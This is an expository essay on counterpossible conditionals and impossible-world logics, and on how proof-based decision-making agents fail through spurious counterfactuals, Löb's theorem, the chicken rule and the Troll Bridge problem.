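The codebreaker can use the vacuist's method. She can suppose that she has a box that correctly solves any problem whose solutions are easy to check, instead of supposing that P equals NP. No fast algorithm could do this, but the box is logically possible. With it she could read the messages, and nothing would follow about scarlet and green.

The program with the two bills can't do the same, because it would have to be given a false answer, that its code yields ten. The box's answers are true, though no fast algorithm could find them. If vacuism is true, "if my code yielded ten, I would get ten dollars" and "if my code yielded ten, I would get nothing" are both true, and so is the same sentence with any other amount. This holds for every option the program has ruled out, so it can't use these conditionals to compare those options.

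Probabilities do not help either. Under an impossible supposition, getting ten dollars and not getting ten dollars would each have probability 1, although their probabilities should add up to 1. Williamson calls it "a fool's bargain" to change the laws of probability to allow for this. The program could instead use whichever payoff it derives first, but then its choice would depend on the order in which it searches.

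Nonvacuism allows the sentence about ten dollars to be true and the one about getting nothing to be false. But in some impossible worlds the program's code yields ten and the program gets ten dollars, while in others the code yields ten and the program gets nothing. Berto and colleagues' system doesn't determine which worlds are closer. Jenny could take a ranking from theorems about reducibility, but those theorems don't rank worlds by what a program wins, so the programmer would have to supply that ranking herself. She could do this easily for two banknotes because she already knows that the program should take the ten.

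## Which rules of inference still hold in an impossible world?

If some counterpossibles are true and others false, the codebreaker may learn something by supposing that P equals NP, but she needs to know which inferences she may then draw. With all the rules of classical logic she can derive even that scarlet is green, and with no rules she can't derive anything. Logicians who want something in between usually start by adding impossible worlds to the theory of closest worlds.

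### Worlds where logic can fail

Formally, an impossible world can be just a list of the sentences that count as true there, and nobody has to believe that such a place exists. Nolan (1997) points out in *Impossible Worlds: A Modest Approach* that philosophers who think of possible worlds as sets of sentences already have impossible worlds too, since some sets of sentences are inconsistent. Lewis couldn't say this, because he thought other worlds were as real as ours, so his impossible worlds would have to contain real contradictions.

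The rule for counterfactuals hardly changes when impossible worlds are included. "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in all the closest worlds where A holds, whether or not those worlds are possible. Every sentence is true in one impossible world, the "explosion" world, but that world is about as unlike ours as a world can be. Worlds where Hobbes secretly squared the circle and everything else stayed much the same are far closer, so "If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children would not have cared" is true.

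Nolan's working assumption is that for every claim that cannot be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. This covers any supposition an agent might make, but it also means that no rule of inference holds in every impossible world. For example, the rule that lets one infer A from "A and B" cannot fail, so under this assumption there is an impossible world where it fails.

The agent can still use conditionals to reason about the actual world. If it accepts "if A were the case, B would be the case" and learns that A is true, it may conclude B, provided that no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. But it can no longer automatically draw conclusions inside the supposition. Nolan asks us to suppose that only two things were the case: that there was a red rose and that there was a red apple. By ordinary logic, it follows that some flower would be the same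 colour as some fruit, but that would be a third thing, and the supposition allows only two.

Few suppositions are this strange. In another of Nolan's examples, he would become rich if he proved that π is a ratio of two whole numbers, which it is not. It seems to follow that he would own more than five dollars' worth of property. Logic doesn't guarantee this, because there are impossible worlds where rich people own nothing. Nolan still thinks the inference is reasonable, because in the closest worlds where he has his proof, the impossibility mostly affects mathematics and doesn't change what it means to be rich. People rely on similar judgments about possible worlds. For example, if Caesar would have used catapults in Korea, it is reasonable to infer that more large rocks would probably have flown through the air there, although his catapults might have thrown burning pitch instead.

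### Keeping impossible worlds at a distance

Adding impossible worlds to account for the codebreaker's reasoning should not take any rules of inference away from the match owner. Nonvacuists can keep her rules in place by assuming, as they did in answering Lewis's argument, that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one. Nolan calls this assumption the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. Classical logic then holds in all the closest worlds where she struck the match.

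French (2024), in *Reflection*, shows exactly how much of vacuist logic Nolan's condition preserves. He translates sentences of a vacuist logic into a nonvacuist logic that includes the condition. The vacuist's "if A were the case, B would be the case" becomes "either A is impossible, or if A were the case, B would be the case". For example, vacuists accept "if Sally were to square the circle, we would not be surprised". A nonvacuist thinks this is false but can accept its translation, because squaring the circle is impossible. French proves that a sentence is a theorem of the vacuist logic exactly when its translation is a theorem of the nonvacuist one. When A is possible, the "A is impossible" part of the translation is false, so the nonvacuist can draw the same conclusions as the vacuist.

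French considers this the clearest positive argument for the condition. It shows why a nonvacuist would want the condition to hold, but people might still use counterfactuals in ways that violate it. Nolan himself has doubts. Suppose that the experts came to prefer intuitionistic logic, which does without the law of excluded middle, and that it led them to breakthroughs and inventions they would otherwise have missed. Someone who now accepts classical logic, but keeps an open mind, may want to say that intuitionistic logic would then turn out to be correct. Experts could behave this way, so the antecedent is possible. But if classical logic is in fact correct, it is correct in every possible world, so the condition implies that this counterfactual is false. Nolan allows that the counterfactual may be about what would count as evidence. French thinks that nonvacuists can explain away all such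 examples.

In *On the use of impossible worlds*, Soto raises a more basic doubt, about whether there is any privileged boundary between the possible and the impossible. He uses Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web, with logic near the centre, where a change would affect almost everything else, and today's weather near the edge. If Soto is right, suppositions become gradually more disruptive towards the centre, but there is no point at which they become impossible. An agent could still draw a line and apply Nolan's condition to it. But the line would determine which inferences the agent was entitled to make, so the agent would need a reason for drawing it there.

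### Three kinds of supposition

Nolan's condition treats everything impossible alike. A chemist who supposes that gold has atomic number 50, when it actually has 79, is supposing something that many philosophers consider metaphysically impossible. But she has not contradicted herself, and she would expect to go on reasoning as usual. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, built a system called SCP that lets her do so. It uses three kinds of world:

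- metaphysically possible worlds, where gold has atomic number 79
- worlds that obey classical logic but break some metaphysical necessity, such as one where gold has atomic number 50
- "anti-logical" worlds, where classical logic itself fails

An anti-logical world is a bare list of sentences. "It is raining" can be on the list when "it is raining or snowing" is not. The rules an agent may use depend on how bad its supposition is:

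| The supposition | Example | Which metaphysical necessities may the agent import? | May it use classical logic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphysically possible | I struck the match. | All of them | Yes |
| Only logically possible | Gold has atomic number 50. | None automatically | Yes |
| Contradictory | It is raining and not raining. | None automatically | No |

To see the difference, suppose first that the match owner wears a gold ring.

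1. She believes: "If I had struck the match on my ring, I would have scratched gold."
2. She also believes that, as a matter of metaphysical necessity, if she scratched gold, she scratched an element with atomic number 79.
3. She could have struck the match on her ring, so she may import this: "If I had struck the match on my ring, then if I scratched gold, I scratched an element with atomic number 79."
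4. From lines 1 and 3, by classical logic: "If I had struck the match on my ring, I would have scratched an element with atomic number 79."

The chemist can use classical logic in the same way, but she has to find her premises elsewhere:

1. She believes: "If gold had atomic number 50, it would have as many protons as tin."
2. She also believes: "If gold had atomic number 50, then it would be a metal if it had as many protons as tin."
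3. From lines 1 and 2: "If gold had atomic number 50, it would be a metal."

Huang and Wen use line 3 to motivate their system because a chemist should be able to say this kind of thing. But the system proves it only with premises like the first two, which are themselves counterpossibles. Even if gold is necessarily a metal, that alone does not allow the chemist to import the fact. The restriction is reasonable because if she could import every necessity, she could import the fact that gold has atomic number 79, and she would have a contradiction. But the restriction also covers the necessity that water is H₂O, which seems harmless. She has to decide which necessities to keep, just as the match owner had to decide whether to keep the fact that the match was dry.

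With a contradiction, the agent gets one line:

1. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining and not raining."

This is an instance of the rule that every supposition implies itself, which holds for all three kinds of supposition. The agent cannot then infer "it would be raining", because that step needs classical logic. People readily accept that sentence, so SCP guarantees less than they would normally infer.

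Huang and Wen found two weaknesses in SCP and extended it to a system called SCP1. In SCP, a supposition may have no closest world, which makes every conditional with that supposition vacuously true. Nonvacuists wanted to avoid this result. SCP1 therefore requires every supposition, even a contradictory one, to have at least one closest world. This gives a new axiom for logically possible suppositions, under which "if gold had atomic number 50, it would not have atomic number 50" must be false.

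The second weakness is that in SCP, worlds obeying classical logic may fall into separate groups, with different statements counting as logically necessary in each. The closest world to ours might belong to another group, so even a logical necessity might not hold there. SCP1 puts all these worlds in one group, and its other new axiom lets an agent use every logical necessity when reasoning from a logically possible supposition. If the chemist counts it as logically necessary that gold does not have two atomic numbers, she can now conclude that gold would not have atomic number 79.

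Neither axiom applies to contradictory suppositions. Huang and Wen say that SCP1 can still handle the claim that Hobbes would have cured sick children by squaring the circle. SCP1 requires at least one anti-logical world where he squares it, so the claim isn't true just for lack of such a world. Huang and Wen argue that the claim will be false unless the model connects the two events. But whoever builds the model writes the lists of sentences, and SCP1 allows her to add "the children recovered" to every relevant list, so it doesn't guarantee that the claim is false.

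Both systems are decidable, meaning that a program could work out whether any given formula is a theorem. They are also too weak for some reasoning that involves no impossibility. If the match owner accepts that the match would have lit if she had struck it, and then learns that she did strike it, she cannot conclude in either system that it lit. This is because the rules do not require the actual world to be among the closest worlds when the supposition is true. Adding Nolan's assumption that no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself would fix this.

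The codebreaker has to decide whether P = NP is logically impossible, as Huang and Wen consider squaring the circle to be. If it is, she can infer only "if P were equal to NP, P would be equal to NP". If she instead counts it as logically possible, because it is not an explicit contradiction, she can reason classically. But she can't then also accept that all the axioms in her proof would still be true, because they imply that P is not equal to NP. She would again have to give up an axiom, and SCP doesn't determine which.

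### Weaker logics and classical ones

One could also give the imagined world its own logic. A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it does not imply every statement. One way to get such a logic is to allow sentences that are both true and false. Suppose that in some imagined world "I struck the match" is both true and false, while "scarlet is a shade of green" is only false. Then "I struck the match, or scarlet is a shade of green" is true, because its first side is true. "I did not strike the match" is also true. The next step in the usual argument for explosion is to eliminate the first side because it is false, and conclude that scarlet is a shade of green. But the first side is also true, so its being false is not a reason to eliminate it.

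This logic still lets her infer A from "A and B", and "A or B" from A. But she can't infer B from "A or B" and "not A", as people do when they conclude that their keys are in the car because they aren't in the kitchen, unless she can assume that A isn't both true and false. Relevant logics are stricter still, because they require the premises and the conclusion to share some content. They therefore reject two inferences that classical logic allows: from a contradiction about rain to any claim about scarlet, and from a premise about rain to the claim that scarlet is or is not a shade of green.

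*Classical Counterpossibles* (French, Girard and Ripley, 2022) keeps classical logic, including its rules for "and", "or" and "not", and changes only the theory of the conditional. A model with two worlds, one possible and one impossible, shows that this can work. Suppose A is true only in the impossible world and B is true in neither. The closest world where A is true is then one where B is not, so "if A were the case, B would be the case" is false even though A is impossible.

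They offer four theories of this kind. Two forbid vacuously true counterfactuals. The others allow them, but only when the antecedent is inconceivable as well as impossible. Kocurek notes that their models leave out logically impossible worlds, so an explicit contradiction is not true in any of their worlds. If it therefore counts as inconceivable, the two more permissive theories agree with vacuism about it. The approaches then give different answers about what would be the case if it were raining and not raining:

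| Conclusion | SCP and SCP1 | Paraconsistent logic | Classical theories that allow vacuous truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be raining and not raining. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It would be raining. | No guarantee | Yes | Yes |
| Scarlet would be a shade of green. | No guarantee | No guarantee | Yes |

For this supposition, the paraconsistent logic comes closest to how people reason. The classical theories do better on suppositions that are impossible but consistent, because the agent doesn't have to give up any rules there.

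French's logic and SCP also differ on ordinary suppositions. "If I had struck the match and dropped it, the carpet would have burned" should entail "If I had dropped the match and struck it, the carpet would have burned", where "and" doesn't imply an order of events. French's logic allows this inference because it has a rule that logically equivalent antecedents can replace each other if they are possible. SCP has no such rule. It picks the closest worlds for each antecedent separately, so it could pick different worlds for these two. That freedom may be useful when antecedents are contradictory, but it is a defect when they are possible, as they are here. Huang and Wen could repair it by adopting French's rule.

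### A dilemma about limited reasoners

The philosopher Jens Christian Bjerring has argued that we cannot use impossible worlds to describe an agent who is competent but imperfect at logic. Before the codebreaker had her proof, she could follow any single step, but she had not worked through the, say, 10,000 steps that lead from the axioms to the conclusion that P is not equal to NP. It is natural to say that she had ruled out every world that contains an obvious mistake, but not yet the worlds where the axioms are true and P equals NP.

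In each of those worlds, the axioms are true and the last line of her proof is not, so one line must be the first that is not true. That line follows in one simple step from lines that are true. The world therefore contains an obvious mistake after all, and a competent codebreaker would have ruled it out.

If we keep adding to the world whatever follows from it in a single step until there is nothing left to add, it will contain both "P equals NP" and "P is not equal to NP", and therefore, by explosion, every statement. Requiring the world to respect only the easiest rules doesn't help if the proof that P is not equal to NP uses only those rules, because a long proof is a series of easy steps. If we require no rules, we allow worlds where it is raining and windy but not raining, and an agent that has to consider those worlds possible can't draw even the simplest conclusion.

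Mark Jago replies that some impossible worlds are more obviously impossible than others. We can order them by how much reasoning it takes to derive an explicit contradiction. Schoonen (2016), in *Thinking the Impossible*, examines this ordering as a step towards ranking worlds for counterpossibles. The ordering gives a sensible answer for the codebreaker. In a world where P equals NP but no attacker could break the codes even in principle, a contradiction is only a few steps away, because a fast method for finding solutions would break them. In a world where P equals NP and the codes are breakable, it may take her whole 10,000-step proof to find a contradiction. Worlds of the second kind are less obviously impossible, so if they count as closer, she may conclude that the codes would be breakable.

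However, the ordering depends on what counts as one step. It also helps much less when the supposition is an explicit contradiction, such as that it is raining and not raining, because every world where that holds is as obviously impossible as a world can be.

Bjerring has also proposed a theory in which impossible worlds obey logics other than classical logic. Someone who asks what would be true if intuitionistic logic were correct can then consider worlds that obey it and reason in them by its rules. But this doesn't help the codebreaker if her proof also works in the weaker logic.

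Soto rejects the demand for a complete set of rules. He imagines asking a mathematician what would have happened if Fermat's Last Theorem had been false. She answers that there would be elliptic curves of a certain weird shape. She knows that 1 = 0 would follow too, but assumes the questioner didn't want to hear that. Her answer draws on the patterns mathematicians used to explore the problem before they had a proof. Soto thinks no formal theory can capture everything people do with impossible worlds, and that this is the main reason such worlds are useful.

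The mathematician doesn't need a world that is closed under every rule. Hers contains only her supposition and the few things she infers from it, and she stops long before she reaches 1 = 0. An agent could do the same by limiting how many steps it takes. It would still need a way to choose which steps to take first, since even a short argument can lead to something useless.

### Why not just change the logic?

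Decision theorists have wondered why an agent should not simply adopt a paraconsistent logic, which would solve the problem if explosion is what makes logical counterfactuals useless. One contributor to an online discussion considered this but decided against it. He argued that even if a logic permitted exactly the inferences people find intuitive, its only justification would be that it matched their intuitions. He thought a theory of ideal decisions should also explain what logical counterfactuals mean, so that something settles which of them are true.

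Another participant replied that an agent uses counterfactuals to choose well, so they don't have to correspond to anything outside its reasoning. This reply is fair but limited. Paraconsistent logics also have accounts of meaning, such as the one on which a sentence can be both true and false, so the lack of such an account is not the main obstacle.

Nolan objects that no weakening of logic goes far enough. One can ask what would be true if it were wrong to infer A from "A and B", yet most paraconsistent logics keep that rule. Logicians have even studied a system in which A does not follow from A. A logic that held in every world one can reason about would have hardly any rules. If defenders of a weakened logic admit that it fails in some impossible worlds, and use counterfactuals to talk about those, they could have used counterfactuals from the start and left their logic alone. Kocurek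 and Jerzak's *Counterlogicals as Counterconventionals* also avoids changing the logic, but does so by letting the supposition change what logical words mean.

Nolan's argument is strongest against replacing classical logic everywhere. An agent could keep classical logic for its beliefs and use a paraconsistent logic only when reasoning within a supposition. The paraconsistent logic would need to handle only the impossibilities the agent is likely to consider.

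A paraconsistent logic would not be enough for the program that has to choose between two bills. The program supposes that its code yields ten, but it also traces through its source code and finds that the code yields five. The logic keeps it from inferring from this contradiction that scarlet is a shade of green. But the program also believes that it gets ten dollars if the code yields ten and five dollars if the code yields five. If its logic still lets it use those conditionals, it concludes both that it would get ten dollars and that it would get five. To find out what the ten-dollar bill is worth, it has to leave out some fact about its own code, and the logic doesn't determine which one.

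## How can an agent weigh an action it can prove it will not take?

If the program with the two bills chooses by searching for proofs about its own behaviour, it can do worse than fail to work out what the ten is worth. It can prove, without any mistake, that if it takes the ten it gets nothing, and take the five for that reason.

### Two short programs

Demski and Garrabrant write the five-and-ten problem as two programs. The universe pays out whatever the agent picks, so it outputs 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of this form, where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10:

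"If the agent outputs 5, the universe outputs *x*, and if the agent outputs 10, the universe outputs *y*."

If it finds a proof of such a sentence in which *x* is greater than *y*, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

Each program can refer to its own code and the other's, using a standard trick that lets a program contain a description of itself. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, which can prove facts about what programs do. The "if" is the material conditional, which is true whenever its antecedent is false.

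If the agent's proof search is long enough, it always outputs 5, even though one would expect it to find no proof that 5 is better and to output 10 by default.

### Löb's theorem

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Mathematicians take it for granted that whatever they can prove is true. One might expect Peano arithmetic to prove this about itself, at least one sentence at a time, in the form "if P is provable, then P". Löb showed that it can do so only for sentences that it can prove anyway. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is:

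□(□P → P) → □P

To prove P, it is therefore enough to show that P would be true if a proof of P existed. To see why, suppose arithmetic proves "if P is provable, then P", and let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P". Logicians have a method for constructing such self-referring sentences.

1. Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable, because that is what L is.
2. If L is provable, then it is also provable that L is provable, since arithmetic can check a proof.
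3. From these two, P is provable.
4. By the starting assumption, P is then true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 show that if L is provable, then P. That is L itself, so L is now proved.
6. L is therefore provable, and by steps 1 to 4, P follows.

When P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, the statement "if P is provable, then P" amounts to the claim that arithmetic is consistent. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove this only if it can also prove that 0 = 1. An agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic therefore cannot prove that its own reasoning is consistent unless that reasoning is inconsistent, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

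### A proof that the ten brings nothing

Among the sentences the agent looks for, let P be the one with *x* = 5 and *y* = 0. The first half of P correctly gives the payoff for taking the five, and the second half is the claim that if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing.

1. Suppose P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of P. In P, *x* is greater than *y*, so the agent outputs 5.
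3. The universe then outputs 5, which makes the first half of P true.
4. The agent does not output 10, so the second half is true as well, because its antecedent is false.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Arithmetic can prove steps 1 to 5 from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds a proof of P and outputs 5.

Step 2 assumes that the agent will find a proof if one exists, but the agent's search has a time limit. The argument still works if the limit is long enough, by versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

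Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Its conclusion about the ten is a spurious counterfactual, which the Alignment Forum's *Spurious Counterfactuals* defines as an action's unduly low evaluation that is provable only because it is self-fulfilling. Here, the proof leads the agent to reject the ten, and the conclusion is provable only because the agent does so.

### Why more thinking does not help

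The agent cannot find an error by proving more, because everything it has proved is true. It can also prove, from the universe's code alone, that if it outputs 10, the universe outputs 10. This is consistent with the spurious conclusion, because together the two conditionals imply only that the agent does not output 10, which is true.

Extra search time hurts this agent. If its search ended before it reached the spurious proof, it would fall back on its default and get ten dollars. It can't learn from experience either, since it never takes the ten dollars and so never sees the result of doing so.

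Checking the proof more carefully does not help, because a misleading proof can be valid. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that receives a proof from outside. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. A malicious proof searcher can mislead this agent by giving it a valid proof whose conclusion the agent makes true by acting on it.

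Replacing proofs with probabilities does not help either. In a comment on Slepnev's *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), a reader imagines a universe where one action yields 1,000 and another yields 5. The agent gets its probabilities from a separate module, which assigns 99 per cent to "if the agent takes the first action, it gets 1" and 99 per cent to "if the agent takes the second action, it gets 5". The agent therefore takes the second action. Both statements are then true, the first because the agent does not take the first action, so grading the module on how much probability it gives to false statements would reveal no fault in these two.

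Uncertainty about the situation does not solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same reasoning about the case in which it does.

### Searching from the best outcome down

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly, because their agent outputs 5 when it finds a proof and 10 when it does not. A fairer procedure treats all actions alike. Soares and Fallenstein give one that works as follows:

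1. Sort the possible outcomes from best to worst.
2. Start with the best outcome. For each action in turn, ask whether Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent takes this action, this outcome results".
3. Return the first action for which it does. If there is none, go on to the next outcome.
4. If there is no such proof for any outcome, return the first action on the list.

For the two bills, the procedure starts with the outcome of getting ten dollars. It can prove from the universe's code that taking the ten leads to that outcome, so it returns that action.

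The procedure takes a description of the agent as an input, so it can also judge which action would be best for some other agent, but this judgment can be wrong. Suppose the other agent always outputs Low, the outcome is 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low, and the procedure considers Med before High. Arithmetic easily proves that this agent never outputs Med, so by explosion it also proves "if the agent outputs Med, the outcome is 3". The procedure finds this proof in its first round and returns Med as the best action, although the best action is High.

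If it had considered High first, it would have given the right answer, but only by luck, because it would have named High even if High had paid nothing, as long as 3 was still at the top of its list. Soares and Fallenstein note that such errors can arise whenever the agent provably does not take some action.

The procedure does better when it evaluates itself. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that some program runs the procedure on its own description. Suppose arithmetic proved that this program will not perform a certain action, such as taking the five.

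1. By explosion, arithmetic would also prove that if the program took the five, it would get the best outcome on the list.
2. The procedure would therefore find a suitable proof in its first round, and return some action.
3. That action could not be the five, or arithmetic would have proved something false.
4. So it would be another action, for which arithmetic also proves that it leads to the best outcome. The program takes that action, so it really gets the best outcome.

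If there is no action that arithmetic proves the program will avoid, then none of the conditionals the procedure finds can come from explosion, and they all reflect what the environment does. In both cases, the program gets the best outcome that it can provably attain. This argument depends on the order of the search. If arithmetic proves that the program avoids an action, it also proves that the action leads to every outcome, including the best, so a program that looks for the best outcome first would have a reason to take the action.

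The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The procedure needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can determine whether a proof exists, however long it might be. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best choice, not to write a usable program. They also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Step 3 seems to need the slightly stronger assumption that arithmetic proves nothing false, since a consistent system can still prove false claims about which proofs exist. Finally, arithmetic must be able to prove what each action leads to, which it often cannot do if the environment involves chance or contains other agents searching for proofs about what this one will do.

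Even when all this holds, the guarantee covers only what the program gets, not what it would have got by acting differently. Suppose the only outcomes are ten dollars and five, and the procedure considers the ten-dollar bill first. Its first query succeeds, so it returns the ten. Arithmetic can verify this, and therefore proves that the program does not take the five. By explosion, it also proves that if the program took the five, it would get ten dollars. This does no harm because the search is already over, but it means the program chose correctly without having a correct value for the five.

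### Limits and search orders

Slepnev's 2010 post described a simpler agent that could run on an ordinary computer. It searches for proofs up to a fixed length and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved. Slepnev observed that the theorem this agent acts on must be true, because the agent makes the antecedent true by acting. A reader added that, if the length limit is high enough, no other action can have two different provable payoffs. If one did, it would be provable in arithmetic that the agent doesn't take that action, and therefore that taking it would yield a higher payoff than the chosen action, so the agent would have taken it. The agent can't use this argument to predict its own action, because it would first have to prove that arithmetic is consistent.

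*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) calls the limit on proof length a "magic constant" that one cannot derive from the universe's code. If the limit is too low, the agent misses the proof it needs. Without a limit, the agent needs some other reason to stop searching, and it may stop at a spurious proof.

An agent could also look for short proofs first and act on the first payoffs it finds. Demski and Garrabrant agree that this works for the two bills, since a few lines are enough to prove that taking the ten yields ten. But the universe's code could be long and convoluted while still provably paying out whatever the agent picks. The genuine proof would then be longer, because it has to work through all that code. The spurious proof bypasses the code and stays about the same length, so the agent finds it first.

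One of Slepnev's readers hoped to use proof length to tell the two kinds of conditional apart. A conditional would count as silly if the easiest way to prove it was to refute its antecedent or prove its consequent outright. Slepnev answered that he could defeat any such test by adjusting the formal system to make some proofs longer than others.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out exactly how the order matters in a simple class of cases. The agent has a halting oracle. For each action, it asks about the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff. Suppose that it asks first whether the ten pays 0, and first whether the five pays 5:

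1. Suppose arithmetic proves that the agent does not take the ten.
2. Then "if it takes the ten, it gets 0" is provable by explosion. The agent asks about 0 first, so it records 0 for the ten.
3. For the five it records 5, which is provable from the universe's code.
4. It therefore takes the five. So if it is provable that the agent does not take the ten, it does not take the ten.
5. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that the agent does not take the ten, and the agent takes the five.

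The derivation needs the agent's search order as a premise. Without it, step 2 would establish only that a proof exists, not that the agent acts on it.

If the agent instead begins with the highest possible payoff for every action, the argument fails at step 2, because the agent would record the highest payoff for the ten. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for this class of agents, no other order guarantees the best result for every possible set of payoffs. The proof covers only universes in which the payoff depends only on the action taken.

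### Playing chicken

Instead of relying on the order of its search, an agent can have an explicit rule for the dangerous case. Slepnev's 2011 post, which credits the idea partly to Vladimir Nesov, sets out this procedure:

1. If arithmetic proves that the agent does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, find a provable payoff for each action.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

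Decision theorists call the first step the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe". Applied to the two bills, it rules out the spurious proof. The universe's code shows that taking the ten pays ten. If arithmetic also proved that taking the ten pays nothing, then arithmetic would prove that the agent doesn't take the ten. The rule would then make the agent take it, so arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If arithmetic proves only truths, there is no such proof, and the agent takes the ten for the right reason.

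An agent can be programmed to act against a proof about its own action. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), one reader objected that if an agent's analysis of its code predicts one action and it takes another, it needs a better way to analyse code. Nesov replied that the agent needs a response ready for every result the analysis might return, before it knows which results are possible. For example, a programmer can write "if the analysis returns *ten*, take the five". A correct analysis will then never return "ten", because the agent would respond by taking the five, so the agent never actually defies a proof.

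Benson-Tilsen describes the rule as deliberate sabotage of the agent's self-knowledge, and considers it unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also requires a reasoner that draws every consequence of what it has proved. Garrabrant gives the example of a theorem prover that works haphazardly. It might prove "I take the five, and 1 + 1 = 2", which would not trigger the rule, without ever proving "I take the five", which would. It could then use the sentence it proved to complete the same circular argument.

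### Troll Bridge

Troll Bridge is the hardest known problem for the chicken rule, and for proof-based choice in general. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic. In the simplest version, the troll blows it up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic, the system the agent reasons in, is inconsistent.

| What the agent does | Arithmetic is consistent | Arithmetic is inconsistent |
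|---|---|---|
| Crosses the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Stays off the bridge | 0 | 0 |

The agent crosses if it can prove that crossing pays 10, and otherwise stays off. Let C be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The agent can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that C is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing pays 10.
3. Arithmetic can check that the agent has this proof, so it can prove that the agent crosses.
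4. Arithmetic therefore proves that the agent gets 10 and, by C, that it gets −10. So arithmetic is inconsistent.
5. The troll then blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
6. So if C is provable, C is true. By Löb's theorem, C is provable.

The agent concludes that the bridge would blow up if it crossed, so it does not cross. Almost every mathematician believes that arithmetic is consistent, and if it is, a program that simply crossed would get 10.

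An agent that acts only on proofs could reasonably stay off the bridge, since it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent and so can't prove that the bridge is safe. But it should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead it is certain of disaster, as though crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Restating the agent's argument does not justify its refusal to cross. The restatement goes, "If I crossed, I would have proved my own logic consistent, and only an inconsistent logic can do that, so I had better not cross." A chess player could reject a queen sacrifice in the same way, reasoning that she would only make such a move if she had gone mad, and that a mad player would lose. But she has to work out what the move leads to before she can tell whether it is mad. If she assumes from the start that it is, she may reject a winning move.

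Sam Eisenstat devised the problem and gave an early version, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5, in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. Garrabrant had conjectured, roughly, that a conclusion really follows from a supposition if it is much easier to prove from that supposition than the opposite conclusion is. In Eisenstat's example, one can prove in arithmetic that crossing leads to the bad result and cannot prove the opposite, yet it does not seem that crossing would lead to the bad result.

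According to Eisenstat, the argument goes wrong where it infers, from the agent's crossing, the proof that must have led it to cross. This inference is logically valid, but it runs backwards, from an action to its cause. Pearl's method for causal counterfactuals avoids such inferences by deleting the equation that determines the action. Eisenstat points out that no good equivalent exists yet for reasoning about what a program outputs.

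One might hope that an agent that assigns probabilities would weigh the small risk that its logic is faulty. Suppose the agent follows the chicken rule, so it crosses at once if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it compares expected payoffs and stays off the bridge if they are equal. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

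1. Suppose it is provable that crossing pays −10. The agent gives probability 1 to whatever is provable, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from staying off.
2. If it crosses anyway, the expected payoffs cannot be the reason, so it must be the chicken rule.
3. The troll then blows up the bridge, and crossing does pay −10.
4. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing pays −10.

The agent stays off the bridge, and this time that is clearly the wrong choice. It would refuse to cross even if the explosion cost a millionth of a dollar and a safe crossing paid ten dollars, because it assigns probability 1 to an explosion if it crosses. Random exploration does not help if the troll also punishes random crossings. An agent that learns from experience might cross safely many times, collect the reward each time, and then stop crossing permanently once it found the proof.

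The chicken rule causes this by bringing in impossible worlds. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so there are mathematical structures, called models, that satisfy all its axioms and also the false claim that arithmetic is inconsistent. In some of these models, it is "provable" that the agent does not take the ten, so the chicken rule makes the agent take it. These models are the only worlds an agent can use to work out what follows from an action it will not take.

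These models work for the ordinary choice between a five and a ten, since the ten still pays ten dollars in them. But suppose the universe pays nothing for the ten if it is provable that the agent won't take it. An agent that took the ten would really get ten dollars, because nothing provable is false. But in every model where the chicken rule makes the agent take the ten, it is provable that the agent won't, so the ten pays nothing. The agent can therefore conclude that the ten is worthless and take the five.

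Without the chicken rule, the original spurious proofs would return, and the agent would need some other protection against them, such as the best-first search. But that search does not prevent the false certainty either, as the first agent at the bridge shows.

### Putting another program in the agent's place

*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, a LessWrong post, tries to avoid the impossible supposition. It argues that an agent should not judge an action by what would have to be true for a competent agent like itself to choose it. For example, a professor who imagines slashing the tyres of his own car might reason that he would never do so without a good reason, so perhaps he needed an excuse to miss some dreadful event. But if he wants to know what would happen if he slashed them here and now, his reason is irrelevant, and the answer is four flat tyres.

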